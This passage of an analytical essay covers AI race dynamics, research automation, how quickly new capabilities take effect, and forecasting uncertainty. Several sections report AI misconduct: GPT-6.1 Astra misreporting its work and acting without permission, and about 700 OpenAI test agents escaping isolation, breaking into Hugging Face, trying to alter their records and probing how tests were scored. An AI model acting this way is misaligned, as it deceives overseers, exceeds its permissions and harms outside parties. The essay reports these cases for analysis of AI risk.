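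Having more developers also creates a danger that this model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome even if all of them mean well. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to build, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one builds it is 65%.

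### When the better team can lose

The result about information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. A lead of 0.01 then wins as surely as a lead of 1, so a team in a close race gains a lot from a small cut in safety. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that all teams choose their safety level once, before the race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption of a certain winner. In their version, two states compete, and a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

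e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning, so luck matters a lot. At m = 10, the same lead gives a 95% chance. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness (m) has a large effect on safety in close races. For two equally capable states with maximum enmity and full knowledge of each other, the equations give an equilibrium safety level of 2/m, capped at 1. The states take every precaution at m = 2, but their safety level falls to 0.5 at m = 4 and 0.2 at m = 10. In the original model, their safety level would be zero.

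This changes the conclusion about information. In one simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up, and a state that learns it is close gains too little from cutting corners to justify the risk.

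Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which either side can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of taking them but shares the benefit. This probably fits AI better than the original assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because a developer can do harm without first winning a race. In the summer of 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents, given a cybersecurity test, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

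Nobody has measured m for AI. Competition for customers does not look very decisive so far, because recent open-weight models have matched the leading closed ones within four to seven months in AISI's cybersecurity tests. If that continues, better public information about capabilities should reduce the danger on balance. But decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Once the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, it spent heavily and worked in secret.

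### Evidence from companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is the most direct test of the theory. In this laboratory game, participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their general willingness to take risks could not fully explain this. However, the participants were not running companies, and their choices put no lives at risk.

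In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar response to rivals to its safety policy. It said that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on those of its least careful competitor, as in the race models.

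Release dates are weaker evidence of competitive pressure. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Competition would explain this schedule, but so would faster research. A better test would be whether companies spend less time than usual on safety testing when a rival is about to release a model.

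On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than the previous version about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone than that version to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily.

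The decision had a commercial cost because it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had often launched products for the programmers that it and Anthropic both want as customers. The case is good evidence that competition does not always determine whether a company releases a model, since a simple race model would predict that OpenAI would release it anyway.

Several circumstances made restraint easier, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it had a strong new product to sell. Amodei had just called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive had agreed. TechSpot reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had also warned AI companies that the Senate would act if they did not slow down, and that OpenAI announced a slower pace of development little more than a week later. The defects also mattered to customers, who would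 not want an agent that lies about its work. Restraint would have been harder if the model had been dangerous only to outsiders.

Besides cancelling one release, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions. When eWeek published *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI had not given a date for resuming its largest training run. It also began to require stronger isolation for research programs that run code written by its models. These measures slow development, whereas shelving a model mainly delays its effects on the public. But OpenAI introduced them after security failures, so they don't show that it would have accepted the same delays before any failure.

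Anthropic's statements show that it faces competitive pressure and also tries to use that pressure to improve safety. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the company committed in September to admitting independent evaluators but did not commit to slowing down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes good safety practices attractive to others. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He also admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence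 as well as towards better practices, which does more harm than good if those practices are still inadequate, as he believes they are.

### The United States and China

US officials often describe AI as a contest with China that only one side can win. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched recent American reasoning models, and President Donald Trump called it a "wake-up call", as LawAI recounts. Trump rejected the September 2026 call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led, "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* connects these statements with a race model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. In the model, the more the winner is expected to gain, the fewer the situations in which agreeing to slow down makes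 sense for both sides.

Companies make similar arguments. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, has proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of US capacity, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

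The gap in compute between the United States and China is already large. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove, and from that inferred the site's electrical power. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger held about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. It checked the power estimate against the capacity of the substation and backup generators.

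Chips, rather than electricity, are the main limit on Chinese compute. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of energy as the chips used at Chinese sites, so a Chinese site with the same power supply as an American one would have only about 40% of its compute. China's Horinger site should grow by more than 70% by 2028, but the American site Colossus 2 will grow too.

A country's total compute is hard to infer from a single data centre. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including some rented abroad or smuggled in, but gave the figure only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, later put the total at 4.6 million. It also estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that leading Chinese models were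 only about 6.5 months behind American ones, ServerNews reports. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage equals about three years of growth. The Institute for Progress attributes much of the difference between three years and 6.5 months to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another.

If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, slower American progress would slow them too, so American restraint might not simply give China the lead. mtslive makes this argument in *America First* but calls it speculation. It would also apply less to a Chinese company with enough chips to make its own advances.

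### How research automation raises the stakes

AI research automation could turn a small lead into a large one. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Suppose two developers follow this path, one three months behind the other. When the second developer starts, the leader's software is about one and a half times as good. Fourteen months later, the leader's software is about ten times as good, although the second developer is still three months behind.

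If r is below 1 and compute stays fixed, the same three-month head start instead gives the leader a smaller and smaller advantage. The laggard might also copy the leader's methods or model. Copying could matter more than any difference in research speed, because the laggard wouldn't have to do the research itself.

Automation would also make differences in compute matter more. In the growth equation with λ = 0.5, a country that used 16 times as much compute to run automated researchers would progress four times as fast from the same starting point. The chip shortage that now keeps Chinese developers months behind could then make them fall further behind every month, unless they could keep copying.

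In terms of the race models, a lead that grows by itself makes the race more decisive. But once the gap is wide, the leader has room to be careful. The most dangerous period might therefore come just before the gap opens, when the rivals are close and both expect a small advantage to become permanent. A developer that fears this period has reason to automate its research early, and doing so helps bring the period about.

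### Objections to the race account

A leader with a secure advantage should be able to be cautious, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it takes every precaution once its lead is at least as large as e. In practice, nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted the United States to be further ahead before it slowed down. None had a clear answer, although Chinese models have consistently trailed on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

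The leader's caution may also fail to reassure the laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard will hold off on using a risky technology until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related result in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Export controls that widen the American lead could therefore make the United States more careful and China less so. The model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute suggests that a laggard stops racing when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply does not have that effect.

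Customers may punish unsafe products before governments do. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this in a race model by giving developers who skip precautions some chance of being found out and losing all their sales. Suppose two developers divide a market in proportion to their speed, and one can double its speed by skipping precautions. Its share rises from half to two thirds if it is not found out. If the chance of being found out is above 25%, its expected share falls below half, so it would do better to take the precautions, ignoring what they cost.

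This probably works well for faults that customers notice, such as those of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it works less well when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or appears only after the company has won the market. Courts can make companies pay for harm to these other people, but usually only after the harm is done. Liability protects least against the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it owns.

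Describing AI development as a race can also help to create one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Companies that sell AI to the government or oppose regulation benefit from this message whether or not it is accurate.

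Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a costly precedent. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had built four. Even so, the American total passed 1,000 by 1965.

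Rivals can see attempts to slow AI development as attempts to gain an advantage. Amodei proposed pacing development while keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Even with less talk about China, the commercial race would continue because OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing for the same programmers.

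## From a new capability to its effects: internal use, release and copying

The impact interval begins when a developer has a working model. The developer's staff use it first. The company may then release it and later cut the price, while rivals build models that match it. Eventually somebody publishes an open-weight model that is about as good. Each step gives more people access to the capability, but some effects occur while only the developer's staff can use the model.

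### Internal use

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, working with agents and generating data. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the jump to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which it described as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to sell.

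By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models inside the companies and sell only products built on them.

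Using a model only internally would keep it away from criminals and stop rivals from training their own models on its answers. The model could still help build its successor or get out of a test environment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Chan and colleagues also point to a political danger, because people with secret access to a much stronger system could use it against institutions that have nothing comparable, for instance to persuade key decision-makers.

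Companies do not publish how long they use models before releasing them, but the time between a model's announcement and its release gives a lower limit. Epoch AI dates the announcement of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, just under four months later. OpenAI must have had the model for some time before announcing it. A system like Model 2 may never be released.

### Release and falling cost

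Companies can also stagger a release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. The rollout began on 3 September, first to organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

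NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT-6 Astra* gives the price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. In the tests that Chan and colleagues used, a model wrote about 500,000 tokens in the equivalent of a researcher's working day, which would cost $25 at Astra's price. The full bill could be several times higher because agents often read much more than they write, but it would still be far below a researcher's daily pay.

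Prices for a given capability then fall, sometimes quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that DeepSeek's R1 cost a thirtieth as much as OpenAI's comparable o1, whose first version had come out about four months earlier. A price cut that large creates new uses. For example, a company that paid $1 per document to have AI check a sample of its contracts could check thirty times as many for the same money.

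Hardware requirements fall too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. Users can then get that performance without an account with any AI company.

### Rivals and open-weight versions

Leading companies catch up with each other in weeks or months. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 on Epoch AI's capability index, in November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (153.7) about three weeks after Gemini, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) after eleven weeks, and Meta released Muse Spark (155.1) after twenty. The margins of error are wider than the differences between these scores, so these lags only roughly show how long catching up takes. Three weeks is too short to copy a model, so OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.2 while Google was still working on Gemini 3 Pro.

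Open-weight developers take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model. For each day, it measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. The average gap was eight index points. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the best open-weight models could handle tasks about a third as long as the leading closed models.

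Other estimates vary with the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
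| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Same | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to well-known tests, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. The gap can also be larger on hard tasks than the averages suggest. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible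 reason, which would make sense if a model trained on another model's answers learns common skills more easily than rare ones.

All these lags compare open-weight models with models whose scores are public. If the leading companies kept their best models internal, the measured lag could fall to zero even if open-weight models did not improve. The lag is also longer than the table shows if it is counted from when a capability first exists. If a company uses a closed model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, the full lag is ten months, but the public knows about the capability for only the last six.

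Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that nobody controls access to these models, so users can easily get around their safeguards. Kimi K3 helped with attacks on software without refusing, so users had little to get around.

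### Why software can take effect quickly

A trained model is a set of files. Training it may take months, but copying it takes very little time, so a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies on different jobs the same day. By contrast, each new doctor needs years of training.

Improvements spread just as easily. When a developer replaces the model behind an online service, every user gets the new one without installing anything. A business whose programs already use an OpenAI model can switch to Astra by changing the model's name in its code, although a careful business would test the new model first.

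New models can also work with the software people already have. OpenAI says Astra can fill in online forms, update a company's customer records, and install and test programs. An insurer may therefore not have to replace a twenty-year-old claims system before an agent can use it.

These advantages became visible in cybersecurity soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had reported a spike in newly disclosed software vulnerabilities and interpreted it as a sign that AI was finding flaws in large numbers.

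### Mathematics

In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The problems were hard, but their solutions were already known. Ten months later an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

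By July 2026, someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone could verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its translation into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October.

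On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean long, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, as its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records.

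The 16 months from the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis belong to the development interval, because the models had to improve. The impact interval was very short. The local smoothing proof was published eight days after it was discovered, and the Riemann proof was certified one day after its release. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis also became established results at once. The effects outside mathematics are slower, because the proof does not by itself break any encryption or make any computer faster.

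### Historical ciphers

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. In February 2026 he noted on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), that AI had failed at a simple TV-series puzzle that hid the letters of a name in the prime factors of a large number. A tester at Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, spent months asking leading models to solve an important historical cipher, but none produced a verified solution until Claude Fable 5.1 did.

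OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, Tomokiyo said by October that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. Some of these people used Anthropic's models, so Astra was not the only cause.

Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave Astra a single instruction and a low-resolution scan of an encrypted letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter contained about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, and several signs could stand for the same common letter of the alphabet. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Astra searched the web and found a historian's partial key that nobody had connected with this letter. The key covered 33 kinds of sign, which made up about a third of the text. Astra worked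 out the rest, and the whole job took six hours.

A wrong key would almost certainly produce nonsense, so a readable and historically consistent text is strong evidence that the solution is correct. But Church found solutions much harder to verify than to generate, and took the result to Tomokiyo. A historian at King's College London had another reason to be confident, because Napoleon's own letter survives and sets out what the coded message should contain.

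Ciphers on the list were solved so quickly partly because many had received little attention. Historians could have solved some of them with traditional methods, but that would have taken weeks of work, and they had more important things to do. The ciphers that remain unsolved tend to have little related material for a model to draw on.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests that each agent was supposed to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents exchanged messages, gained internet access without permission, and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that most of the activity seemed aimed at learning how the tests were scored.

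The impact interval ended before the model was released, without customers adopting it or criminals stealing it. This was not the only such event that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and that both companies paused some of their evaluations.

The fast spread of AI capabilities also helped the victim, Hugging Face. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released only in June, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

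### Slow cases and the "normal technology" argument

Driverless cars have spread far more slowly. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, and its own analysis of 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Yet Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026 after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo has to add cars and prepare for each new city, and a regulator can withdraw permission at short notice.

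The labour market has also changed slowly. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out people whom companies never hired because AI could do the work, so it probably understates AI's effect on employment.

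Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect most effects of AI to follow this slower pattern, with the transformation of the economy taking decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate the invention of a method from the development of useful products, the decision to use them, and their spread through society. Better models speed up the first stage, but the later ones depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around electric power. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine or driving, users and regulators also want evidence that a system is reliable, and they can only collect some of it by using the system cautiously in the real world.

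Access to AI does not mean that it has changed how people work, even if AI needs less rebuilding than electricity did because offices already have computers and networks. METR's *Notes* describes a test in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic checks. Astra's results show a similar gap. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. An agent that fails more than a quarter of such tasks could not run a payroll department unsupervised.

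Organisations can adopt AI quickly and still see slow results, as scientific research shows. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the number of good ideas from ten to thirty, the laboratory still tests ten. It may benefit from choosing better ones, but its backlog grows by twenty a month. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for those who fund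 science.

Chan and colleagues accept much of this, writing that even AI far better than people might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulatory approval all take time. But they think AI research may be an exception, because the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and the companies that would automate it know it well and stand to gain a large advantage over their rivals. AI developers could therefore adopt each new model within days, while hospitals were still evaluating one from several years earlier.

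The Hugging Face case shows another limit to the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption explains why benefits and job losses take time, since both require many organisations to change. But a serious attack requires only one capable user or a badly contained test. Slow average adoption is therefore good evidence about economic growth over the next few years, but weak evidence about how soon the first serious harm will occur.

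### What makes the interval short

These cases can't support a statistical rule because there are too few of them and they are well known for being fast or slow. But they do suggest what to look for in a field.

| Field | Is the work digital? | How people check a result | Who has to approve it | Impact interval so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | A computer checks the proof | Nobody | Days |
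| Historical ciphers | Yes | The right key gives readable text | Nobody | Weeks |
| Attacks on software | Yes | The attack works or fails | Nobody whom an attacker obeys | From before release to a few months |
| Laboratory science | Partly | Experiments | Funders, sometimes regulators | Fast for ideas, slow for tested results |
| Driverless cars | No | Millions of miles of driving | Regulators | Six years and continuing |

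Office work is largely digital, but a person still has to read the output because nobody has an automatic check for whether a business plan is sound or a letter will offend a client. An automatic check also has to cover what people care about. For example, code that passes its tests can still be too messy for a maintainer to accept.

Regulation delays the effects of a new capability only when those using it comply. It can hold back a car company for years, but it doesn't delay a criminal who ignores it and uses an open-weight model.

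Progress in a field can also speed up once people build a way to check its results. Mathematicians spent years translating existing mathematics into Lean before AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Without that work, human referees would have had to read the proof.

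## Why acceleration makes forecasts less reliable

Forecasting progress that feeds back on itself requires knowing how fast the doubling time is shrinking. Nobody can measure that rate well yet, and small errors in estimating it can shift a forecast by decades.

### How a small error becomes a large one

When AI has fully automated research and compute stays fixed, the outcome depends on λ − β, the gap between the returns to extra research labour and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Call this gap φ (phi). Whenever software quality rises by 1%, its growth rate rises by about φ%. If the growth rate starts at g0, then after t years

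growth rate = g0 / (1 − φ × g0 × t)

The growth rate is ten times its starting value once the bottom of the fraction has fallen to 0.1, which happens at

t = 0.9 / (φ × g0)

The table sets g0 at 1 per year. At that rate software quality multiplies by about 2.7 a year, close to recent estimates.

| φ | Growth rate after one year | Time until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.25 years |
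| 0.1 | 1.11 | 9 years |
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 45 years |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | Never |

After a year, the growth rates in the last three rows differ by at most 0.2, yet they lead to a tenfold speed-up in nine years, in 45 years or not at all. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so researchers could not distinguish these three cases with a measurement that imprecise.

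Errors in φ matter most when φ is close to zero. Lowering φ from 0.40 to 0.38 delays the tenfold speed-up by about six weeks, but lowering it from 0.04 to 0.02 delays it by more than 22 years. An error in g0 is less serious, because doubling g0 only halves all the times.

The example leaves out growth in compute, which could let software progress settle at a high rate even with φ below zero. The formula also omits the shortage of compute for experiments, the length of training runs, tasks that AI cannot do, and physical limits. It holds φ constant, although φ must eventually fall, and it starts from full automation, whose date is uncertain. Including some of these factors would make forecasting easier. A minimum time for each training run, for instance, would rule out the fastest outcomes. But most of them would add another number to estimate.

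### When improvements arrive at random

The formula gives a single date for each value of φ, as if progress were smooth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the same feedback but lets improvements arrive one at a time and at random. Each improvement multiplies software quality by a fixed factor. When φ is above zero, better software makes the next improvement likely to come sooner.

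Li and colleagues use the central values of Chan and colleagues, which give a φ of 0.39 and a starting doubling time of about 4.5 months. With these numbers, the smooth equation reaches its vertical asymptote after 16.65 months. Adding randomness replaces this single date with a range, but does not affect whether the model has an asymptote.

They also ask how soon an observer could recognise the explosion. The observer has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate or an increasing one, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The task is deliberately easy because the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and exactly how much faster improvements would come if progress were accelerating.

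| Size of each improvement | Average date of the asymptote | 90% range | Average date of detection | Average time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

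The date of an asymptote is fairly predictable when progress consists of many small improvements, because luck averages out. With a few large improvements, it could be very early or very late. The chance of an asymptote within a year is negligible with 1% improvements, 14% with doublings and 20% with tenfold jumps.

Observers also detect acceleration late when each improvement is large. If each improvement is a doubling, they need to see nine before they can detect it, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

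Getting closer to the date narrows the forecast range in months, but not relative to the time remaining. With doublings, there is a 90% chance that the remaining time is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. When a doubling takes one month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months, so the late end is still more than three times the early end.

All these figures depend on knowing φ exactly. Li and colleagues also model uncertainty in φ, using a published 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09. In the smooth version of the model, this gives a 26% chance of no explosion. If one does occur, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because waits become arbitrarily long as φ approaches zero. A forecast that gives only a median date therefore leaves out the chance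 of a much longer wait or of no explosion at all.

A fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it removes the asymptote, which agrees with Ord's result about generation times. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the same central values, the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

The model's main weakness is that its results depend heavily on the size of a typical improvement in AI research, which nobody knows. Li and colleagues also assume that improvements are independent and never turn out to be mistakes, and they leave out limits on compute and data. They present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

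A real observer would know less about the starting rate and would have trouble even counting improvements. For example, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, it withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. But the observer could also interview researchers and inspect their experiments, which may provide earlier warning than a record of arrival times.

### Interacting loops and missing evidence

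Research automation, investment and competition affect each other, so errors in forecasting one tend to spread to the others. A model that is better than expected will probably do more research, earn more revenue and alarm more rivals. If all three influences turn out 20% stronger than forecast and their effects multiply, progress is 73% faster than forecast. A forecaster who treats the three as independent will think this combination very unlikely, although one unexpectedly good model could cause it. A credit crisis could also weaken all three at once.

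Growing compute makes forecasts even more sensitive to r. If the compute is used only to run automated researchers, each doubling of it eventually leads to four doublings of software quality at r = 0.8 but nine at r = 0.9. No published estimate of r is precise enough to distinguish these two values.

Forecasters also need good data on current capabilities, and those data are getting worse. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a gap equal to 16 months of progress at the recent doubling time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single test task could have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR has to time people on each one and pays them at least $50 an hour. A 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 per person, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

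Trials that compare work with and without AI face a similar problem. METR reported that in its second trial with software developers, one participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

Some of the best evidence never becomes public. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR included in its assessment. Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. Someone forecasting in October from public models alone would have missed all three.

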